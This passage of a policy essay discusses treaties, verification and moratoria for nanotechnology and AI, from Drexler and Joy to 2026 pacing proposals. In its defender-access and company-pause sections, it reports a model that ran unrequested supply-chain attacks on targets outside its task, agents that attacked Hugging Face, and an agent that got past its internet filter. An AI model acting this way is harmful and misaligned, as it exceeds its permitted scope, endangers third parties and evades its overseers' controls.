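A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. Anthropic's 2026 policy, under which the company may decline to pause if it lacks a significant lead, is consistent with Drexler's reasoning. But a company whose rivals are only months behind may never judge its lead large enough to pause.

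### Early access for defenders

AI companies have also begun to let defenders use dangerous capabilities before the public can. OpenAI did this with the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through its Daybreak programme.

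Defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally good tool. This is a modest form of Drexler's head start. It has advantages over an active shield, because repairing software threatens nobody and thousands of organisations can each repair their own systems without anyone having to build a single defence that covers the world.

It depends on organisations making the repairs. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used in May, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 34 per cent of the main health service trusts in England. Peterson and colleagues thought that slow adoption was the main obstacle to secure computing, because researchers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. An AI that rewrites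 old software cheaply might help, though hospitals and power companies would still have to test and install the result before open-weight models caught up.

The tool can also attack, as Joy feared a shield would. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2 per cent of runs the model tampered with software that others would install and completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders who receive the unrestricted version therefore have to guard against the model as well as the attackers.

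## Treaties and the problem of verifying them

A government that fears a rival's lead in molecular nanotechnology can try to stay ahead, as Drexler advised, or propose limits on both sides. Few governments would rely on trust alone, because a side that cheated might gain a decisive advantage. A treaty would therefore need a way for each party to verify that the others are complying. Between 1997 and 2005, three writers on arms control proposed what such a treaty might cover, but none of them fully solved the problem of verification.

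### What the proposals would ban

Gubrud thought that people gave up on arms control too easily. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he accepted that a complete ban on making weapons with assemblers looks impossible to verify, but he thought the greatest danger was the quantity of arms that self-copying machines could produce. A state could promise not to build up arms in such quantities or prepare the facilities to do so, and its treaty partners would check by keeping agreed monitoring systems on its territory. He wanted states to set this up in peacetime because he expected a race to be much harder to stop once it had begun.

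He drafted no treaty and did not specify what the monitors would measure. If his figures are right and mature machines can complete a build-up in about a day, monitors must detect the preparations, and the other parties must respond within hours. Early machines would be easier to watch because they would depend on special facilities and feedstocks. Mature ones might draw their materials straight from the environment, leaving inspectors no facility to watch.

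Gubrud also expected states to withdraw from a weak agreement in a serious crisis, just when they would need it most. In the long term, he proposed an integrated international security system, under which nations would keep their local laws but no longer rely on separate, opposed armies. They would then no longer be rivals who need to check on each other, but this system would be harder to achieve than the treaty. In the nearer term, he wanted a global ban on placing weapons in orbit and on aiming ground-based weapons at satellites.

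The physicist Jürgen Altmann looked for limits that an inspector could apply with a ruler. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control*, a report that he expanded into a book the next year, wanted states to restrict weapons before any army had them. He was concerned with military uses of nanotechnology in the broad sense, most of them ten or more years away, and he treated the assembler as a visionary idea. He proposed limits in seven areas:

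- a ban on self-contained sensors smaller than about three to five centimetres;
- a ban on guns and ammunition that contain no metal, and on very small missiles;
- a ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes to the body that have no medical purpose;
- a ban on reusable armed vehicles, ships and aircraft without crews;
- a ban on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, with exceptions for uses such as surgery and inspecting pipes;
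- a ban on weapons in space;
- stronger chemical and biological weapons treaties, which would explicitly cover artificial agents smaller than a cell.

The ban on small machines would apply to civilians as well as armies. It would apply regardless of how a machine works, how autonomous it is or whether it carries a weapon, because an inspector can judge size and movement from the outside. Inspectors with microscopes would visit military bases, factories and biological laboratories. The ban would cover free-moving replicators without anyone having to define "replicator", but it would not cover nanofactories, which stay in one place.

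If states would not ban armed robots, Altmann wanted them to require a person to approve every use of a weapon. He admitted that inspectors could not check compliance, because engineers could easily change the software that enforces the rule, and he thought inspecting it would be far too intrusive. He kept the rule anyway, since most laws of war have the same weakness and courts or other states judge breaches afterwards. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar commitment in November 2024, agreeing that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

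Military secrecy was a bigger obstacle to verification. Civilian firms accept inspections of their accounts and workplaces, but armies depend on hiding what they can do. Altmann reasoned that if only intense inspection can contain the new weapons, and such inspection would stop armies from functioning, then national armies can no longer guarantee security. He therefore reached a position close to Gubrud's, favouring a gradual move towards an international monopoly on legitimate force.

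He hoped that the United States would restrain itself first, because it was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. His proposed ban would have required the United States to remove the missiles from its Predator drones, but it kept them. Russia and Ukraine have since used small armed drones in enormous numbers. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014 but had not agreed on a ban after ten years of talks.

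Howard (2002), the editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, made the most sweeping proposal. His paper, *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, sketched two versions of a treaty for "inner space", his term for the world of atoms and molecules. The first adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 almost line by line. It would allow peaceful nanotechnology but forbid all nanotechnological weapons. States would be responsible for what their companies did, and would open all their facilities to inspectors from the other parties on reasonable notice.

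The notice period makes sense in the original treaty because it applies to bases on the Moon, which nobody can move before inspectors arrive. A laboratory, however, could remove evidence in an afternoon. Howard recognised that there would be far more facilities to inspect than in space, and suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention. He left open who would separate defensive from offensive research, and how inspectors could examine a company's work without exposing its trade secrets.

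His second version would prohibit nanotechnology altogether. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a worldwide monitoring system, carry out challenge inspections of suspicious sites and refer offenders to the UN Security Council. Howard left the details of verification to an annex, which he did not draft.

*Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, a short Foresight Institute notice on the proposal, objected that such a ban, if enforceable, would halt practically all scientific and technological advance. This is an exaggeration, but the scope of the ban is a real problem. Jacobstein pointed out that a definition of nanotechnology based only on size would include most of chemistry. A ban on assemblers alone would be much narrower, but in 2002 diplomats would have had to define a machine that nobody had fully designed.

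Howard saw that this made good timing difficult. Diplomats who act early do not know what to prohibit, and those who wait may face an industry too large to restrain. He asked only that governments start discussing the subject, and *From the Lab to the Battlefield?* (Gsponer, 2002) repeated the call later that year. The UN's Conference on Disarmament already had an agenda item on new weapons of mass destruction, but it was deadlocked.

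### Drexler on inspection and cooperation

In 1986 Drexler considered a verifiable worldwide ban and thought it almost impossible, for two reasons. The first is that the banned work would be hard to define. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, so a treaty can distinguish work on them from other activities. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would find no natural point at which to set the limit.

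The second reason is size. Reactors and missiles are large enough that inspectors can limit the strength of a secret force. Replicators would be microscopic and AI software has no physical bulk, so nobody could be sure that no laboratory was close to a decisive breakthrough.

Drexler's argument about definition is weaker than he thought, because a treaty can set a line where no natural one exists. Ordinary chemistry also leads in small steps to nerve gas, yet inspectors have visited chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. An agreed line can therefore be useful, although some states will cross it.

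Drexler's argument about size is stronger. He concluded that each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, in a relationship "as close as the most thorough cooperation imaginable." If rivals could accept that, they might as well develop the technology together, which he thought could even be easier to negotiate. In arms control, each side tries to hinder the other and argues over words, while engineers on a joint project work towards a shared goal using the common language of mathematics and diagrams. The United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s.

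But he did not think joint development would be enough. It could give both sides equal power without making either safe, because each could remove the threat by striking first, like two gunmen with weapons drawn. It would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents. He therefore went back to favoring a lead for the democracies and active shields, with a role for the Soviets if they would accept one.

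Rivals soon accepted more inspection than they had before. In December 1987, the year after Drexler's book appeared, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each then stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could measure and examine large containers leaving the gates but could not walk through the design offices. This worked because missiles are big. Drexler thought nanotechnology would require much more access than this.

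### Testing the 99.99 per cent argument

In 2000 the Foresight Institute warned in its Foresight Guidelines that a 99.99 per cent effective ban "would result" in development by the few who evaded it. Jacobstein's 2006 version softened "would" to "could". The drafters also feared that a strict treaty would disadvantage only the countries that obeyed it, and they did not endorse one.

The argument depends on what the percentage measures. Suppose each of 200 states keeps the ban with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − *p*²⁰⁰, which is about 87 per cent if *p* = 0.99 but only 2 per cent if *p* = 0.9999. A ban that was 99.99 per cent effective in this sense would therefore probably be kept by every state.

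A state that breaks the ban must also finish its project before anyone stops it. The next table assumes that inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret project each year it runs, and that other states always stop a project once they know about it.

| Chance that each state complies | At least one state tries | At least one finishes a five-year project | At least one finishes a one-year project |
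|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 87% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.999 | 18% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.9999 | 2% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Even mediocre inspectors get several chances to detect a slow project. Gubrud expected the first assemblers to need a programme costing billions of dollars, and thought it foolish to expect a small team to build one soon. As long as that remains true, few actors could break a ban, and each would need years to do so.

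The ban becomes more likely to fail as the technology gets cheaper and more people can use it. If a million people had the skill and equipment to build a nanofactory, and 0.01 per cent of them defied the ban, that would be a hundred people. The risk also grows the longer the ban lasts. If the probabilities in the table apply to a single year, 200 states have 10,000 chances to defect over 50 years. Even if each state has a 0.9999 probability of complying each year, the chance that at least one tries to defect is about 63 per cent.

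States also do not decide independently whether to cheat. Evidence that one was cheating would push its rivals to cheat too, so violations would tend to cluster. This makes it somewhat more likely than the calculation suggests that no state cheats, but it also makes a general collapse of the treaty more likely.

A ban on molecular nanotechnology could buy time while the technology is hard to build. Once it is easy to build, a ban would fail if one undetected nanofactory were enough to supply everyone else.

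### Biological and nuclear precedents

Jacobstein cited the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of a failed ban, writing that it was "being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry." States signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It prohibits developing, making or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

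The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes and factories that developed weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries could not send anyone to check. Western governments suspected the truth, but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed one of the institutes, defected in 1989.

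This case weakens the table's assumption that inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a large project each year. Biopreparat was huge and ran for well over a decade, but outsiders had no right to enter and its buildings looked like ordinary pharmaceutical plants. A molecular manufacturing programme could hide in the same way among legitimate chemistry laboratories.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so its history does not show that they would have failed. Negotiators worked for years on a protocol that would have added them, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not detect violations and would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and defence laboratories. Howard had listed the same conflict between inspections and commercial secrecy among his unsolved questions.

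Nuclear non-proliferation has a better record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty was only one reason for restraint, since many countries also relied on American protection or had little use for a bomb.

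The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has failed in several places. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme beside the sites that inspectors visited, and the programme was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places.

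The world could survive these failures and learn from them. A treaty on mature nanofactories would leave less room for error, because a single factory that escaped control could make others. Still, Jacobstein suggested that new sensors might make treaties easier to verify, at least when the inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect. This is another reason to reach an agreement early, while the advanced states still have that advantage.

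### Verifying limits on AI

Drexler had doubts about banning AI because he thought anyone might write the software in a basement. But frontier AI now depends on large numbers of scarce chips, so negotiators have something physical to count. A centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, which its owner can hardly hide from satellites and electricity suppliers.

Inspectors who know where a data centre is still need a way to check what it computes. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the training the developer had declared. If the developer used one chip in every hundred for a forbidden run, and each of those chips held evidence of it, a sample of 300 would have about a 95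 per cent chance of including at least one, whether there were a hundred thousand chips or a million.

Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore recommended overlapping methods. They identified six that are largely independent: security features built into the chips, two types of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A defector exposed work at Biopreparat that satellites could not, which suggests that the human methods matter. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules for work using thousands of advanced chips, but warned that engineers had yet to build many of the devices or properly test them against attack.

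*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that states may refuse an agreement simply because they cannot verify it, so the choice of limits has to take account of what inspectors can check. Altmann had likewise considered inspection when he chose his size limits.

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

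An undeclared cluster just under the limit could not break the ban quickly, because sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 100 such clusters working together could reach that total in about 18 days if their connections were fast enough. Sixteen chips fit into two ordinary servers, so inspectors enforcing this limit would have to look inside many small businesses and universities as well as giant data centres.

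Better algorithms would make even these limits too generous over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which brings back Drexler's problem in full. Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell whether a mathematician has found a more efficient way to train a model. A treaty limited to very large runs would be far easier to verify but would control less.

Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that even large-scale controls would last. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that states cannot enforce non-proliferation of AI because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They preferred to strengthen defences against misuse, because relying on non-proliferation would leave society fragile when it failed. Like the 99.99 per cent argument, theirs applies well to capabilities that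 many groups can already afford, but less well to the newest models, which only a few companies can train.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor model for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. It places its main burdens on states without nuclear weapons, whereas in AI these two countries have the strongest models and the most to hide. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer model because each leading power had to let the other inspect it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that states could reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level that nuclear arms control had managed, provided they prepared in advance. He wanted them to develop inspection methods that protect secrets and to start a partial system that they could expand quickly if leaders decided to act.

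### The US–China dialogue

The two governments took a small step in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi. On 25 September, the United States announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Drexler had complained that arms negotiators argue over words that each side defines to suit itself, and the different names for these talks may be an example of that.

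The incident channel resembles an article in Howard's first draft, under which states would immediately warn each other of dangerous objects or phenomena. The channel could prevent a government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But it would depend on honest reporting, and the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk deaths shows that a government may lie when the truth would reveal a secret programme.

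Neither a channel nor a dialogue limits what anyone may train, so there is nothing yet to verify. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The next exchange is due by November.

Technical work on verification could begin without agreement on limits. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments. The measurements were meant to check compliance with a treaty that had been waiting for ratification since 1974, and both countries ratified it in 1990.

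## Moratoria and the case for giving up the research

The treaties that Gubrud and Altmann wanted would have restricted weapons and left most research alone. Others have asked for the research itself to stop. A moratorium stops it for a set time or until some condition is met, while relinquishment means deciding not to pursue it because of its dangers. Bill Joy made the best-known case for relinquishment in an April 2000 article in *Wired*.

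### Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that he enjoyed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but that physicists later persuaded him nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999 one of them told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy then reread Drexler, found some of his safeguards naive, and concluded that a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

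Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew how a message can multiply out of control, but the worst it can do is disable a machine or a network. Self-copying products of the three technologies could do similar damage to living bodies and the environment.

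Joy also thought that far more people would be able to cause such damage. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually needed large facilities. He expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were doing most of the work, for profit, so governments could not confine it to secret laboratories as they had with the atomic bomb. Anyone can copy an idea, so controls that begin after the discovery come too late.

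Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He thought people who fled into space might take their problems with them. Defensive shields, he argued, would be at least as dangerous as the threats they guarded against, and Drexler's might attack the biosphere as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He concluded that the only option left was to limit the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This argument works only if every alternative fails, and Joy gave little attention to safety limits built into the machines.

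The history of the atomic bomb convinced Joy that people should act early. Fear of a German bomb had driven the American project, but the physicists kept working after Germany surrendered. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Joy thought such a race was very hard to end once it had begun. He thought people in 2000 had one advantage, because no war was forcing them to hurry.

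His main precedent was the American decision, announced by President Nixon in 1969, to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Inventing such weapons takes enormous effort, but others can then copy them easily, so a strong country that develops them may mostly be arming its weaker enemies. This reasoning fits MNT well, because one stolen nanofactory could make more nanofactories.

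The precedent is weaker in two other respects. The Soviet Union secretly built up its own biological programme after signing the treaty that followed. The United States gave up biological weapons, but its laboratories went on studying dangerous microbes for defence, and genetic engineering began there a few years later. The case therefore supports giving up one use of a field, which is much less than Joy asked for.

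Joy believed governments could verify relinquishment, though with difficulty. Inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He accepted that people would lose some privacy. He thought work on the Biological Weapons Convention had laid much of the foundation for verification, but the United States rejected inspections under that treaty a year later.

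If governments had followed Joy's advice on nanotechnology, they would have spent the next twenty years policing research towards an assembler, which nobody was close to building. He was more accurate about AI, predicting that computers would be powerful enough for intelligent machines by 2030.

### The ETC Group's moratorium

Three years after Joy's essay, the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, argued in *The Big Down* (2003) that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" until society had broadly understood and assessed it. The group's more urgent demand, repeated from an earlier call, was for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials (Semiconductor Digest, 2003).

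ETC Group worried that nobody had tested the health effects of nanoparticles. Its *Size Matters!* (April 2003) added that there seemed to be no government rules in Europe or North America to protect workers and consumers from them. The group also had an economic objection that Joy had hardly raised. It argued that each industrial revolution of the past five centuries had made some people very rich while leaving poor people worse off, at least for the first few generations. It wanted an international convention to evaluate new technologies before they spread.

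The two demands differ in whether anyone could tell that they had been met. Toxicologists can test whether a particle damages the lungs, but no test can establish that society broadly understands molecular manufacturing, so that part of the moratorium could last indefinitely. Freitas's 2000 proposal was much narrower, covering only experiments with replicators able to feed themselves in the wild.

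The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) attacked the idea of halting all nanotechnology research, a broader halt than the ETC Group had proposed. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* objected more directly, pointing out that Pat Mooney, the ETC Group's director, wanted to delay nanotechnology even though he believed it could end hunger and disease.

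### Drexler's four rejected strategies

Drexler had already considered such proposals in 1986, in chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*. He began with personal restraint, in which individual researchers refuse to do dangerous work. He thought this would achieve almost nothing, because in a diverse world someone else would do the work.

Campaigners could instead press for a ban in their own city, country or alliance. Drexler thought this would be worse than useless, because a popular movement can stop research only where the people hold power, so its greatest possible success would be to let a more repressive state develop assemblers first. He considered nuclear disarmament more reasonable, because a state cannot govern territory with bombs and a disarmed population could still resist an invader. But a state with replicators or advanced AI, he argued, could rule or exterminate even "a nation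 of Gandhis".

He understood why local bans appeal to people. Stopping a local polluter reduces local pollution, so campaigners might expect a local ban on a global danger to be at least a good start. He also feared that a campaign would alienate the researchers who shared its concerns.

A negotiated worldwide ban seemed more promising to Drexler, but he rejected it because he thought nobody could define or verify it. The remaining option was a ban imposed by force, which would require one power to conquer and occupy nuclear-armed rivals, then watch the whole world forever while suppressing its own research. Drexler doubted that anyone could trust such a power. He expected somebody to develop the technology in secret eventually, after the ban had prevented open work on defences.

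He still thought pressure from activists would be essential, because the democracies would need "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone particular threats until they were ready. Activists could, for example, campaign against autonomous replicators without opposing research on shields.

Drexler's case against local bans assumes that a rival is close behind and will keep working at much the same speed if the leader stops. In 1986 he had the Soviet Union in mind, but it dissolved five years later. If rivals are far behind, or mostly follow what the leader discovers, stopping the leader slows everyone.

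### The replies to Joy

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers but objected in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that his remedy was too broad. In Kurzweil's view, nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, which many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons, so there was no single programme to stop. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave only terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise. It would also mean telling millions of cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled because somebody might misuse the science.

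Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment. Researchers would give up replicators that can survive in nature, as the Foresight Guidelines recommended, and replicators that carry their own instructions. Regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance would deal with the remaining danger, so his plan would also reduce people's privacy somewhat. Since Joy had asked only for limits on technologies that are "too dangerous", the two men mainly disagreed about which technologies those were.

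He found the example of computer viruses reassuring because he thought the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the good done by computers and networks. He argued that deadlier replicators would provoke a much stronger response. But defences against computer viruses improved because people survived the early attacks and learned from them, which might not be possible with a replicator able to destroy the biosphere.

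The philosopher Max More asked in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world from working on these technologies, when governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He called voluntary relinquishment a fantasy and enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia".

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that people could choose which technologies to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his argument that nobody can say even now whether cars have been good for society on balance, so nobody can judge a technology in advance. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including forecasts that the research will turn out well.

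John Seely Brown, of the Xerox research centre PARC, and Paul Duguid (2001) accused Joy of tunnel vision in *Don't Count Society Out*, meaning that he looked at a technology alone, left out society, and assumed the technology would continue in a straight line. They recalled a physicist who in 1940 promised household power from uranium, and experts who in 1974 expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, though it had about 100 by then.

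Genetically modified crops were their example of society slowing a technology. In the late 1990s the industry seemed unstoppable, but within a few years protesters, regulators and shoppers had forced it to retreat. Aventis earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated. But this kind of pressure works after a product has reached the public, which is too late if nobody can recall it.

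Brown and Duguid also argued that a replicator needs suitable surroundings, which people can change, as they did when they built sewers and adopted rules of hygiene. Brown and Duguid expected the first artificial replicators to be weak and easy to contain. Their argument is persuasive about accidents with early machines but not about deliberate misuse.

Their warning against simple extrapolation has held up well for nanotechnology but badly for AI. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and learning ability of a five-year-old. Anyone who postponed preparing for AI because of this claim would have been caught unprepared.

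### What the disagreement turns on

Kurzweil and Drexler both feared that a ban would leave the work to worse people. The history of MNT is some evidence against this. Nobody banned it, but mainstream researchers mostly left it alone, and by Phoenix's estimate it attracted very little money. No underground group is known to have overtaken the mainstream researchers. A small group can continue a field cheaply when the necessary tools are common, but it will struggle when the next step needs a large programme. This history is little guide to what rival governments would do, since they can pay for large programmes and do not need to work underground.

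A delay makes people safer only if they use the time to improve their protection faster than the danger grows. Joy's essay gives no date or condition for resuming the research, and he seems to have regarded some knowledge as permanently too dangerous. Under Drexler's selective delay, people would keep working on defences while the threat was postponed.

Kurzweil's point about cancer patients can be put into numbers. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose some technology would prevent all these deaths but also carries a risk of killing all eight billion people alive. A one-year delay costs 10 million lives, so it saves lives overall if it reduces that risk by more than

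10⁷ / (8 × 10⁹) = 0.00125,

or about an eighth of a percentage point. A 50-year ban would have to reduce the risk by more than six percentage points. A short delay is therefore easy to justify if the risk is at all serious and the time is well used, while a ban lasting generations needs much stronger evidence. The calculation counts only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay, and someone who expects the ban to put worse people in charge might conclude that even a short one increases the risk.

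### Calls to slow AI

The first widely noticed call to pause AI came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI that same year. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

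In October 2025 the same institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The proposal is closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's, because it would leave existing AI products alone. But it has the same weakness as the ETC Group's demand about molecular manufacturing, since nobody has defined how much agreement or support would be enough.

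An open letter of July 2026 used a milder word in its title, "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, the head of Anthropic used the same word in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His two reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought more powerful agents of that kind could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. He believed that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

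Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where they can.

Amodei did not want a halt, and he wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China throughout, partly by restricting China's supply of chips. The plan is a version of Drexler's selective delay, in which the leader uses some of its lead to be careful. Amodei wrote that abandoning AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Similar arguments had appeared in the dispute over Joy's essay.

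Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because AI that speeds up AI research does so inside the companies, whether or not they release it.

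The companies' motives are open to question. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards a stock-market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning that competition. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their position as well as the public. Competitors who agree to limit their progress may also break antitrust law, and Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

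### Company pauses and binding pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work in 2026. Besides its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It lifted the hold on 28 August and started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Its 11-day halt in September followed an incident in which an agent got past its internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

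These pauses gave engineers time to fix known weaknesses, but no rival had to stop. Losing eleven days did a leading company little harm, but if its competitors are a few months behind, the extra year or two that Amodei wanted would be several times longer than its lead. A company acting alone is therefore unlikely to pause for that long.

A pause that binds rivals needs an authority that can order it and inspectors who can check compliance. In the United States, only the federal government could order one, and President Trump refused, replying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The same article quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Each country's reaction gives the other a reason to keep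 developing AI.

Trump did not soften his position over the following weeks. On 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary accord with six technology companies, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026).

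In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. He argued that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Joy had asked whether people should build such things at all. Amodei's answer depends on every capable developer being careful, and he acknowledged that there are now a sizeable number of them. A federal law could bind the American ones, but it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

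## What governments did about nanotechnology

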